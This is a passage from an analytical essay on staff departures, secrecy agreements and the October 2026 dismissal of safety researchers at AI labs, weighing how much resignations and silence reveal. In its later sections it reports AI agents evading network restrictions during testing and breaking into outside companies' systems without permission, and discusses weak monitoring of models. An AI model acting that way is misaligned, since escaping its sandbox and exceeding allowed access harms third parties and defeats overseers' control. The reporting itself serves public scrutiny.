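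Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the team may have suffered because Sutskever had lost his influence, but if the other source is right, OpenAI never gave the work the priority it had advertised.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the best explanation for the team's end was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Altman and Greg Brockman offered a milder explanation, that they wanted safety work to focus on testing models under development, with less theoretical research on future systems. A company could prefer that method without being indifferent to safety, but the preference does not explain why OpenAI kept refusing the team's requests while the pledge still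 stood. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Lawfare's, that OpenAI gave research on controlling future systems much less support than it had led the public to expect.

### How the exit papers worked

Piper discovered why so few former employees were talking. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vested, or became theirs, over several years. When people left, OpenAI sent them an agreement to sign. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely to be worth millions of dollars. Threatening to take equity that people have already earned is uncommon in Silicon Valley, although confidentiality agreements are common there.

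Documents later leaked to Vox showed how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. The company's terms gave them 60 days, but in at least two cases OpenAI demanded an answer within seven. When one person declined the first agreement and consulted a lawyer, the company made a new threat, to exclude him from future share sales. Because OpenAI was private, staff could normally sell their shares only when the company arranged a sale. A former employee excluded from those sales would keep the equity but might wait years to get any money for it.

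Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He said it made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Because he had not accepted the secrecy clause, he could say publicly that he had given up equity to avoid signing.

Vox published Piper's article on 17 May 2024. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they understood it. The next day Altman admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, apologised, and said he had not known about it.

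Altman's denial soon looked doubtful. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, which summarised the leaked papers, reported that he and other senior executives had signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk. Executives do sign things they have not read, so his signature does not prove that he knew. Fortune (2025) reported that one former employee, Todor Markov, later told a court that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew.

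On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, and would not enforce the ban on criticism. It also promised to remove the ban from its standard exit papers. But NBC Los Angeles reported an exception for people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly said the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Senior people have the most power to negotiate a mutual clause, so the exception probably covered some of the people outsiders most wanted to hear from.

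### What silence and criticism were worth

Before May 2024, the fact that few former employees criticised OpenAI gave outsiders almost no reason for reassurance, because contented and alarmed people had the same financial reason to keep quiet. Outsiders could not account for this incentive because the secrecy clause kept it hidden.

Suppose that 1,000 people leave a lab and 200 of them are alarmed about safety. Some of the other 800 will criticise the lab on safety anyway, out of anger or for personal advantage. The numbers in this example are invented.

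| | Alarmed people who criticise (of 200) | Others who criticise (of 800) | Chance that a critic is alarmed | Chance that a silent leaver is alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts in force | 10 | 2 | 83% | 19% |
| Leavers released | 120 | 40 | 75% | 10% |

While the contracts are in force, silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95 and lowers an outsider's estimate only from 20% to 19%. After the lab releases its former staff, silence becomes mildly reassuring. A quiet departure from OpenAI could therefore mean more in June 2024 than in April, provided that the person was among those released and trusted the company's promise.

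Criticism has a likelihood ratio of 20 in the first row and 12 in the second. It is stronger evidence under the contracts only because the example assumes that the threat deters a larger share of insincere critics than of sincere ones. If it deterred the same share of both, the ratio would stay at 12. The assumption is usually reasonable, since a person who wants revenge or a better job can normally pursue it for less than $2 million. But some people will pay a great deal for revenge, and $2 million may be a small sacrifice for a very rich person. For the assumption to hold, the cost has to be large relative to what the critic owns, as it was for Kokotajlo.

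Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity, since OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's. That hardly weakens the evidence, because he expected to lose it when he made his choice. Leike may have taken a similar risk by criticising the company before it withdrew the terms, but it is unclear what he had signed.

A lab can usually talk about safety just as easily when its safety work is shrinking as when it is growing. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted how often "safe" and related words appeared in articles on OpenAI's website. The count rose from 384 in 2023 to 687 in 2024, the year the Superalignment team closed. These are raw totals, so part of the rise may reflect more articles.

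### Whether the critics were right

Kokotajlo said he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Outsiders had no way to check this forecast about the company's character in 2024. His willingness to sacrifice so much should have convinced them that a well-placed employee sincerely held a bleak view, but of little more, because sincere people can be wrong. Leike's claim about compute was easier to test, and Kahn's sources supported it.

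Some of the critics' allegations were thin. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in a newspaper article that June was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The complaint was probably about the use of GPT-4 in India that Rosie Campbell discussed at the 2026 trial. If so, her testimony suggests that Kokotajlo had found a real weakness in the process, though not a dangerous product.

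Critics may also be aggrieved, as Leike's team probably was after repeatedly losing arguments over resources. But people whose sound warnings are ignored become resentful too, so resentment is little help in telling good warnings from bad ones. It is still a reason to look for support from people who do not share the grievance. Kahn's sources provide only some of that support, because they knew the team's work well and some may have belonged to it, though they did not all give the same account.

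There is also some reason to suspect that critics are helping a competitor. Leike joined Anthropic later in May, and Markov was working there by the time of his court filing. Both could gain if OpenAI's reputation suffered. But a researcher who thought OpenAI careless would naturally look for a job at a lab that seemed more careful, so the move is consistent with either motive. Kokotajlo went on to run the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. His refusal gained him a public reputation, which a cynic could see as his reward, but it was a very uncertain one with most of his family's wealth at stake.

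These doubts matter most for claims about what someone knew or intended. The statement that Altman lied to staff is an inference about his state of mind by Markov, a competitor's employee, and the signatures only partly support it. The doubts matter much less for the exit papers, which anyone could read once they leaked.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a former and a current employee of Google DeepMind. The letter argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold labs to account, but that confidentiality agreements prevented them from doing so.

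The letter asked labs to commit to four principles:

1. They would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise such concerns openly, including with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
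4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The fourth is the most demanding for a company, because it would let employees decide when to break confidentiality. The signatories softened it by accepting that people should use the anonymous route first if one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

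All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signatory who gave his name while working at a lab. OpenAI had already stopped enforcing most of its exit agreements, so fear of losing a job or of other retaliation was evidently enough to keep some people from speaking openly.

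OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. It also said staff could raise concerns in regular question sessions with the board and in office hours with company leaders, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Neither does much to protect someone who fears retaliation. The anonymous hotline the new board had announced in March came closer to what the letter asked for, though an internal hotline does not by itself give staff a way to reach regulators or an independent body.

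Politicians soon cited the open letter, not always accurately. The American legislators Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman that summer that a group of employees had announced in it that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* does not contain that phrase, which closely matches what Kokotajlo wrote about his own resignation. A reader who counted the legislators' account and Kokotajlo's statement as separate evidence would have mistaken one man's judgement for the independent view of a whole group.

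More staff left over the summer, and in August Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had gone. Losing that many people could weaken the safety work, whatever their reasons for leaving. Former staff also became more willing to criticise OpenAI together. In April 2025, twelve of them asked the court in Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief accusing the company of abandoning its mission.

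### Google DeepMind's contracts in 2026

Some contracts at frontier labs still contain restrictive terms. In November 2026, the Washington Post reported that some Google DeepMind employees in London had contracts that barred them from criticising Google even after they left. The newspaper had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), Google says it does not enforce the ban against former staff and has changed the terms for new hires. Employees want the company to delete the clause from existing contracts too.

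Many of them had accepted the clause as a condition of getting the job, whereas OpenAI presented its terms when people were leaving. Google also has less financial leverage over former staff, because its parent company's shares are publicly traded and holders can sell them without the company's permission. Even so, an unenforced clause can discourage people from speaking. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee who thought the clause was meant "to basically intimidate people" even if no court would uphold it. A promise not to enforce a contract also depends on who runs the company later. Silence from people who joined DeepMind's London office on the old terms should therefore carry less weight than silence from those who joined on the new ones.

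The lack of reported bans at other labs does not show that their former staff are free to speak. OpenAI's terms stayed out of the news for years because the people who had signed them could not mention them. Outsiders can learn more by asking a former employee directly whether any agreement limits what they can say. Some who left OpenAI have volunteered that they are under no such obligation. People who are free to speak can easily and truthfully say so, while people under a secret agreement cannot admit to it and would have to lie to deny it. This is one of the few cases where the logic of disclosure unraveling works well, so a former employee who will not answer has probably signed something.

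## The run of departures from AI labs in 2026

In 2026 several people who left frontier labs publicly explained why, which should have made their exits easier to interpret. But so many senior people left, particularly from OpenAI, that commentators began to treat the number itself as a warning. 24matins' *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (2026) counted more than a dozen leaders who left OpenAI between January and late August. Whether that is alarming depends on how many would have left anyway and whether those who left told outsiders anything new.

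| Made public | Person and role | Lab | Reason or circumstances | Next job, if known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Zoë Hitzig, research scientist | OpenAI | Objected to advertising in ChatGPT | – |
| February | Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research | Anthropic | Warned of a world "in peril" and of pressure to set values aside | – |
| June | Noam Shazeer, co-lead of the Gemini models | Google | Moved to a competitor | OpenAI |
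| June | John Jumper, known for the protein model AlphaFold | Google | Moved to a competitor | Anthropic |
| July | Joshua Achiam, chief futurist | OpenAI | Wanted to pursue the same mission outside a top lab | – |
| July | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | OpenAI | Left after OpenAI merged its safety and research teams | – |
| August | Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics | OpenAI | OpenAI thanked her without giving a reason | – |
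| August | Brad Lightcap, former chief operating officer | OpenAI | Wanted to "start something new" | His own venture |
| August | Chris Malone, head of data centres | OpenAI | Neither he nor OpenAI gave a reason | – |
| September | Jacob Coxon, researcher | Anthropic | Thought labs were "gambling with our lives" | – |
| October | David Robinson, head of transparency work on the safety team | OpenAI | Thought the company was not taking enough care | – |

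The table lists well-publicised exits, so it cannot show how common each reason was. It does show that people who left at almost the same time could have quite different complaints. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* treated the two February resignations as one story about commercial pressure on safety work. Hitzig objected specifically to advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought created "potential for manipulating users in ways we don't have the tools to understand", according to intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026). intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) quotes Sharma on a much broader concern, the constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", which he had seen in himself and in society as well as at Anthropic. Outsiders could judge Hitzig's worry by looking at ChatGPT's advertising, but they could check little of what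 Sharma said.

### How many exits chance would produce

Some clusters of exits happen by luck. Suppose a lab has 40 leaders and a fifth of them leave each year. That makes eight exits a year, or two in an average quarter. If each exit is independent of the others and equally likely at any time, the number in a quarter follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k exits) = e^(−2) × 2^k / k!

The chances of zero, one, two and three exits in a quarter are about 13.5%, 27%, 27% and 18%, which add up to about 86%. In the other 14% of quarters, the lab loses four or more leaders, at least twice its average. The chance that a year contains at least one such quarter is 1 − 0.857⁴, or about 46%. Among five labs like this one, at least one has such a quarter in about 95% of years.

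The figures are invented, but they show why a reader who follows all the big labs should expect an "exodus" somewhere almost every year, even if nothing is wrong at any of them.

How unusual the departures look depends heavily on how many people count as leaders. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* cites Business Insider's count of thirteen senior departures from OpenAI in 2026 by 21 August. A lab with 40 leaders and 20% annual turnover would expect about five by that date, and would reach thirteen in only about one year in 400. With 100 leaders and the same turnover, it would expect about thirteen. TechRadar counted Malone, the data center chief, as the fourteenth, although he was not a top executive and reported to a vice president. If lists of departures include people at his level, the relevant number of leaders is probably well above 40.

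News outlets also disagree about what to count. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) reported at least eleven exits at OpenAI between April and mid-July. According to TechRadar, The Next Web counted seven senior departures or replacements over a longer period, from April to the end of August.

The safety-related departures are harder to attribute to chance. Heidecke and Achiam announced in July that they were leaving, and Bakalar left late that month. Axios reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams at OpenAI, also left in July. If ten of the 40 leaders in the example worked on safety, the lab would lose four or more of them in fewer than 0.2% of quarters. Even if their turnover were 40% a year, this would happen in about 2% of quarters.

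But those four people form a group only because commentators put them together after they had left. Achiam had already moved from mission alignment to the job of chief futurist, and Bakalar was an ethicist. If the group included only people who were running the company's main safety teams when they resigned, the July cluster might consist of Heidecke alone. The ten-person group in the example would lose at least one member in 39% of quarters. An outsider testing whether safety leaders are leaving unusually fast should decide who belongs in the group before counting the exits.

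### Why exits come in groups

The Poisson model assumes that exits are independent, which is seldom true inside a company. If the leaders in the example always left in pairs, the lab would still lose eight a year on average, but it would lose four or more in 26% of quarters instead of 14%. At least one such quarter would occur in 71% of years.

A single reorganisation can cause several people to leave. 智东西 reports that OpenAI cut back or closed side projects in video generation, hardware and scientific research to concentrate on selling to businesses. The heads of the Sora video team and OpenAI for Science were among those who left.

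Malone's exit also followed a reorganisation, in which OpenAI moved him under a vice president and divided his work among at least three people. Neither he nor the company explained his exit. The reorganisation makes it fairly easy to understand, but it is still unclear whether he was forced out.

Shares also give people a reason to leave at similar times. Staff who joined a lab together often earn their equity on the same timetable, so they have the same reason to stay until a certain date and are freer to leave after it. A planned stock-market listing can change that timing. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the listing, originally targeted for 2026, would happen in 2027 or sooner. People who had been waiting to sell their shares in 2026 might not be willing to wait another year. Companies also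 often change their management before a listing, whether or not anyone wants to leave.

In *OpenAI人才流失潮在IPO前夕敲响“重大警钟”*, 乐天 (2026) reports that Kevin McCormick, the founder of an AI startup, called the exits before a listing a huge red flag. He thought that Denise Dresser, a senior executive who left in August after less than a year, had probably given up a lucrative pay package. Giving up money makes an exit more informative, as it did for Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024. But McCormick's argument works only if Dresser's next employer does not make up the loss, and her exit would then suggest doubt about OpenAI as a business or a place to work. Her exit surprised some investors, but they attributed the turmoil to the company's fast pace.

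Poaching often removes several people at once, since a manager who moves can bring trusted colleagues along. Three leaders of Stargate, OpenAI's project to build data centres, went to Meta. People can also leave in the same week for different competitors, as Shazeer and Jumper did. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported both moves in June. Neither man was a safety specialist.

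One resignation can also prompt another. Rosie Campbell, who later testified in Musk's lawsuit, left OpenAI in 2024 partly because Miles Brundage had left and the company had dissolved the AGI Readiness team, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Her exit was therefore not a fully independent judgement of the company.

Press coverage can make exits look closer together than they were. Greg Brockman complained that at OpenAI "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise". He has an interest in playing down the exits, but Bakalar's case partly supports his complaint. She left in late July, but the Financial Times didn't reveal it until 10 August. Lightcap announced his own exit the next day, so newspaper readers saw what looked like two departures on consecutive days.

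### Exits and published evidence about safety

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later account of the case by a scientific panel set up by the United Nations. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of both companies' systems, with no human directing the individual steps. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand how much it mattered until an audit in July.

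Neither the February resignations nor Achiam's in early July gave outsiders any useful warning of this. Hitzig left over advertising months before the agents' behaviour began, Sharma worked at a different lab, and Achiam did not cite a particular event.

Outsiders cannot infer from the timing alone why Heidecke left. His exit is the easiest to connect with the incident, because he ran safety systems and his departure became public on 10 July, the same month as the audit. He might have taken the blame for the failure or resigned in protest at how the company handled it. But the merger of the safety and research teams is enough to explain why he might leave, since it put a new layer of management above his job.

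PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a staff memo, obtained by Wired, that is more useful to outsiders than the news of Heidecke's exit itself. In it, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that the company was "training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them after much shorter cycles, and that it therefore had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen was defending a reorganisation and had little reason to exaggerate those problems to his own staff. His memo is direct evidence that safety work had become harder, whatever Heidecke thought of it.

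Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after OpenAI's disclosure. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers spoke carefully to the press but told him privately that they were afraid.

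paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the thread's audience at 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation had drawn. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, likewise describe a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days. The size of the audience is no evidence that Coxon was right. His colleagues' replies are better evidence, at least for his claim about what people inside the labs believed. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on stress-testing alignment at Anthropic, answered that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the missing plan was for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and Hubinger put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

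Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, pointed out that this public support from people still at the company set Coxon's exit apart from earlier ones. It also strengthens the evidence, because Hubinger had not left in anger or joined a competitor, and his answer embarrassed his employer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". Amodei's support is harder to interpret, because a chief executive who wants the whole industry to slow down can use a warning like Coxon's to argue for it.

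After these departures, outsiders had better grounds to believe that people building the most capable models thought those models extremely dangerous. They had not learned of a particular test that Anthropic had skipped or a warning it had ignored.

Outsiders had to look elsewhere for that kind of detail. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and gained access to real organisations' systems without permission. In October METR, which evaluates AI models, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet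 capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples withheld from the public, METR also suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

These findings do not prove that Sharma was right in February. His team had studied defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and models' tendency to flatter users, whereas METR was assessing whether Anthropic could rule out dangerous behaviour by the models themselves. His complaint about pressure on people's values is consistent with weak monitoring, but also with strong monitoring and a dispute about something else.

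Robinson left last, after most of the trouble at OpenAI was public. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, described Robinson's essay in The Atlantic on 3 October and reported that OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new model that week because the model failed the company's own safety tests. Robinson cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, which outsiders already knew about. He argued that the company had thrived by trial and error, that this approach was too dangerous for more capable AI, and that labs should copy the layers of backup in nuclear power stations.

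He offers an insider's explanation for the known failures, which is that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next". Chen's memo supports his description of the pace, but not the claim that the result was careless. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers. The pause and the cancelled launch can support either side, because they show that the company had run into serious problems and that it was willing to stop work because of them.

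Someone who sees resignations as warnings could argue that the useful ones came much earlier. Leike complained in 2024 that safety culture at OpenAI had taken a backseat to products, and two years later the company lost control of its agents in testing. That sequence should make people take his complaint more seriously. Regulators could have used a report of the unauthorised traffic in May, but they could not have used Leike's complaint to prevent the incident, because he gave no date and described no weakness in how OpenAI contained its agents.

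### Overruled or in demand

The people who left OpenAI's safety work may have gone because they kept losing arguments. By August 2026 the company had closed the Superalignment, AGI Readiness and mission alignment teams and put its remaining safety teams under a vice president who also oversees research. Chen said the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. It also makes one executive responsible for both research progress and the work that might slow it down. Robinson's essay fits this reading well and does not sound like a personal grudge. He praised his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, and blamed the company's pace.

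Or they may have left because other people wanted to hire or fund them. Few researchers have tested the most capable models, and more companies need people with that experience every year. Heidecke's predecessor, Lilian Weng, left in 2024 to co-found Thinking Machines Lab. People also left nearly every other part of OpenAI around the same time as the safety staff, including sales, chips, video and data centres. A dispute about safety would not explain why the people building data centres went to Meta, but strong competition for talent would explain their departures as well as those of the safety staff.

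This second reading explains most of the departures on the longer lists. It explains Coxon's and Robinson's much less well, since someone who has a better offer does not need to attack the old employer in public. Outsiders know too little about Heidecke, Bakalar and Agarwal to say which reading fits them. Both readings can also be true of one person, because a researcher who has just been overruled is easier to recruit.

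A higher exit rate among safety staff than among other employees would show that something about their work or prospects was different, but both readings predict a higher rate, so the rate alone would not show which is right. The better comparison is with researchers whom competitors want just as much, such as those who train the models. If safety staff leave faster than those researchers, demand is a weaker explanation.

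The comparison also requires a large enough team. Suppose 12% of a lab's other sought-after researchers leave in a year. At that rate, a safety team of 25 would lose three people on average, and would lose five or more, at least 20% of the team, by chance about one year in six. A team of 250 would almost never lose 20% of its staff by chance.

Where people go next is also evidence of why they left. If labs are simply bidding for safety researchers, each lab should both gain and lose some, and most of the people who leave should take similar or better-paid jobs. If one lab keeps overruling its safety staff, it should lose more of them to competitors than it hires from competitors, and more of the people who leave should go to universities, nonprofits or no job at all.

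Whether the lab replaced the people who left matters more for safety conditions than why they left. OpenAI named Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems while it searched for a permanent successor to Heidecke, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, which is a better sign than a vacancy. *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (Kanchwala, 2026) noted in August that OpenAI had named no replacement for Bakalar, who was reportedly its only dedicated ethicist. OpenAI responded that no single person or team is responsible for ethics there, because several research teams build it into the models, according to a statement quoted in Chinese in IT之家's *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* (2026).

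OpenAI also divided up Malone's job, so splitting a post does not by itself mean that a company has stopped caring about the work. But OpenAI named the people who took over his data centres. If it also said who now does Bakalar's work and what they can do when they object to a product, outsiders could judge whether that work had continued, even without knowing why she left.

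## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

OpenAI gave no reason for Bakalar's exit in July 2026, but when it dismissed safety team members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October, it accused them of mishandling sensitive information. It did not say what the information was, and all three publicly disputed the accusation. Everyone agrees that the exits were forced, but not on whether safety was the cause. The dismissals could affect safety at OpenAI either way.

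None of the three was a top executive, but two had unusually sensitive jobs. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

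### The accusation and the replies

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that the Journal's sources said OpenAI had fired the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals the same day, saying the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depended on.

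The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. The site had published an article on the subject on 1 September. They also denied acting improperly in their dealings with METR. They urged OpenAI to make sure it could still monitor its advanced models closely, keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and protect a culture in which staff could disagree openly.

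OpenAI answered the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, but it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

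Forlini found nothing concrete in the competing explanations. By 9 October OpenAI had not publicly identified what information the three had supposedly shared, who had received it or which rule they had supposedly broken. The researchers had described their own conduct, but readers could not examine the messages and files in dispute.

The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Suppose an employee sends test results to an approved evaluator without the required permission. The company can truthfully say that it dismissed the employee for breaking a rule about information, and the employee can truthfully reply that the offence was safety work. OpenAI's denial would then be accurate, but outsiders would be wrong to conclude from it that the case had nothing to do with safety.

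### What OpenAI told each of them

Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that the cause was how he had communicated with METR, though he wrote that talking to METR was his job.

That reply explains why he was in contact with METR, but not whether he stayed within his instructions. Someone whose job is to pass information to an auditor can still share something the auditor was not supposed to receive, or use an unapproved channel. OpenAI's phrase "outside established company procedures" would cover either. METR published its detailed report on the incident in late August, about a month before the dismissals. If OpenAI objected to something Korbak had shared for that report, it either acted slowly or learned of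 it late. It may instead have objected to something more recent.

Wang's case seems to have had little to do with METR. She said OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. This explains why she could still open the mailbox, but not whether she opened it after the recruiting work ended, or why. OpenAI's access logs should settle that. Her request to IT should also have left a record, which makes her account the easiest of the three to check.

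Balesni was doing what the letter called "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable. The letter said he had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". That suggests good faith, but it also means he, or someone working with him, had to decide which details were sensitive. If OpenAI's rules reserved that decision for someone else, he could have broken them while trying to protect the company. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

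All three have a reason to describe their dismissals as retaliation, since employers in this field will hesitate to hire someone who mishandles secrets. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them are more credible than their theories about its motives, because Korbak and Wang both repeated accusations that make them look worse and gave details that OpenAI could contradict. Korbak's account also matches the Wall Street Journal's first report, but this is weak confirmation because the newspaper's unnamed sources may have heard the story from him or his colleagues.

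Some of the researchers' claims go beyond their evidence. Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". But OpenAI had given her and Korbak some explanation. Her complaint is stronger if she meant that the company had not given them enough detail to defend themselves.

OpenAI's failure to rebut these details publicly is weak evidence that they are true. The company had investigated, so outsiders know it has something to disclose, but it may expect a lawsuit, and it cannot fully describe secret information without revealing it. Those reasons do not explain all the vagueness, because OpenAI could have said whether the recipients had signed confidentiality agreements, or whether it had previously warned the three researchers, without exposing any secret.

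### Three explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation is that the three broke important rules and OpenAI treated them as it would anyone else. The second is that they broke rules but OpenAI punished them more harshly because the information went to a safety evaluator, which might publish criticism. The third is that OpenAI wanted to punish them for their safety work and used the rules as a pretext.

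| What to check | Ordinary discipline | Harsher because of the recipient | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar breaches by other staff | OpenAI usually dismisses people for them | OpenAI is more lenient when the recipient is, say, a supplier | OpenAI is more lenient with staff who do not raise safety concerns |
| Outside evaluators | Little change in their access | They continue under tighter control | They lose access or the help of sympathetic staff |
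| Independent review | OpenAI has little to fear from one | OpenAI resists comparison with other cases | OpenAI resists any review |
| Remaining safety staff | No unusual pattern of punishment | They become careful with evaluators | Other critics lose their jobs or duties |

The three dismissals may have different explanations. The identity of the recipient might explain a harsh punishment for Korbak, but it cannot explain Wang's dismissal if her only offence was reading an executive's email. Because OpenAI described the three together, readers could easily assume that strong evidence against one of them applies to the others.

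Proof that all three broke a rule would not rule out retaliation either. If, hypothetically, one employee in ten had broken a rule about information, a close search of any 30 employees' accounts would find about three offenders. If investigators chose those 30 because they had annoyed management, the offences would be real, but the search would still be retaliation. Outsiders therefore need to know what started the investigation as well as what it found. The article in The Information offers a possible innocent explanation, since a company looking for the source of a leak about monitoring would naturally begin with people who worked on monitoring.

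### The record since October

The best test of whether OpenAI singled out its critics would be how it treated similar breaches, but outsiders know the least about that. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before they were fired. This might suggest that they were singled out, but only if most of their colleagues had kept quiet. People on a safety team tend to post about safety, especially in a month when Coxon's resignation had drawn so much attention. If 60% of the team had been posting regularly, three members chosen without regard to their posts would all be regular posters about 22% of the time. If 90% had been, the figure would be about 73%.

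OpenAI had fired another critic, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* discusses that firing but stresses that the details came from Aschenbrenner himself. His dismissal is a poor benchmark because it is disputed and raises the same doubts. A better comparison would be with employees who had sent similar material to a supplier or customer, including those who kept their jobs. OpenAI could publish, without naming anyone, how many such breaches it found in a year and how many led to dismissal.

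Outsiders know much more about evaluators' access. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors "much more limited access and scope". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements for staff from four outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. 钛媒体's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, relaying a report by China's state broadcaster, says the agreements let the assessors examine internal models, source code and training data.

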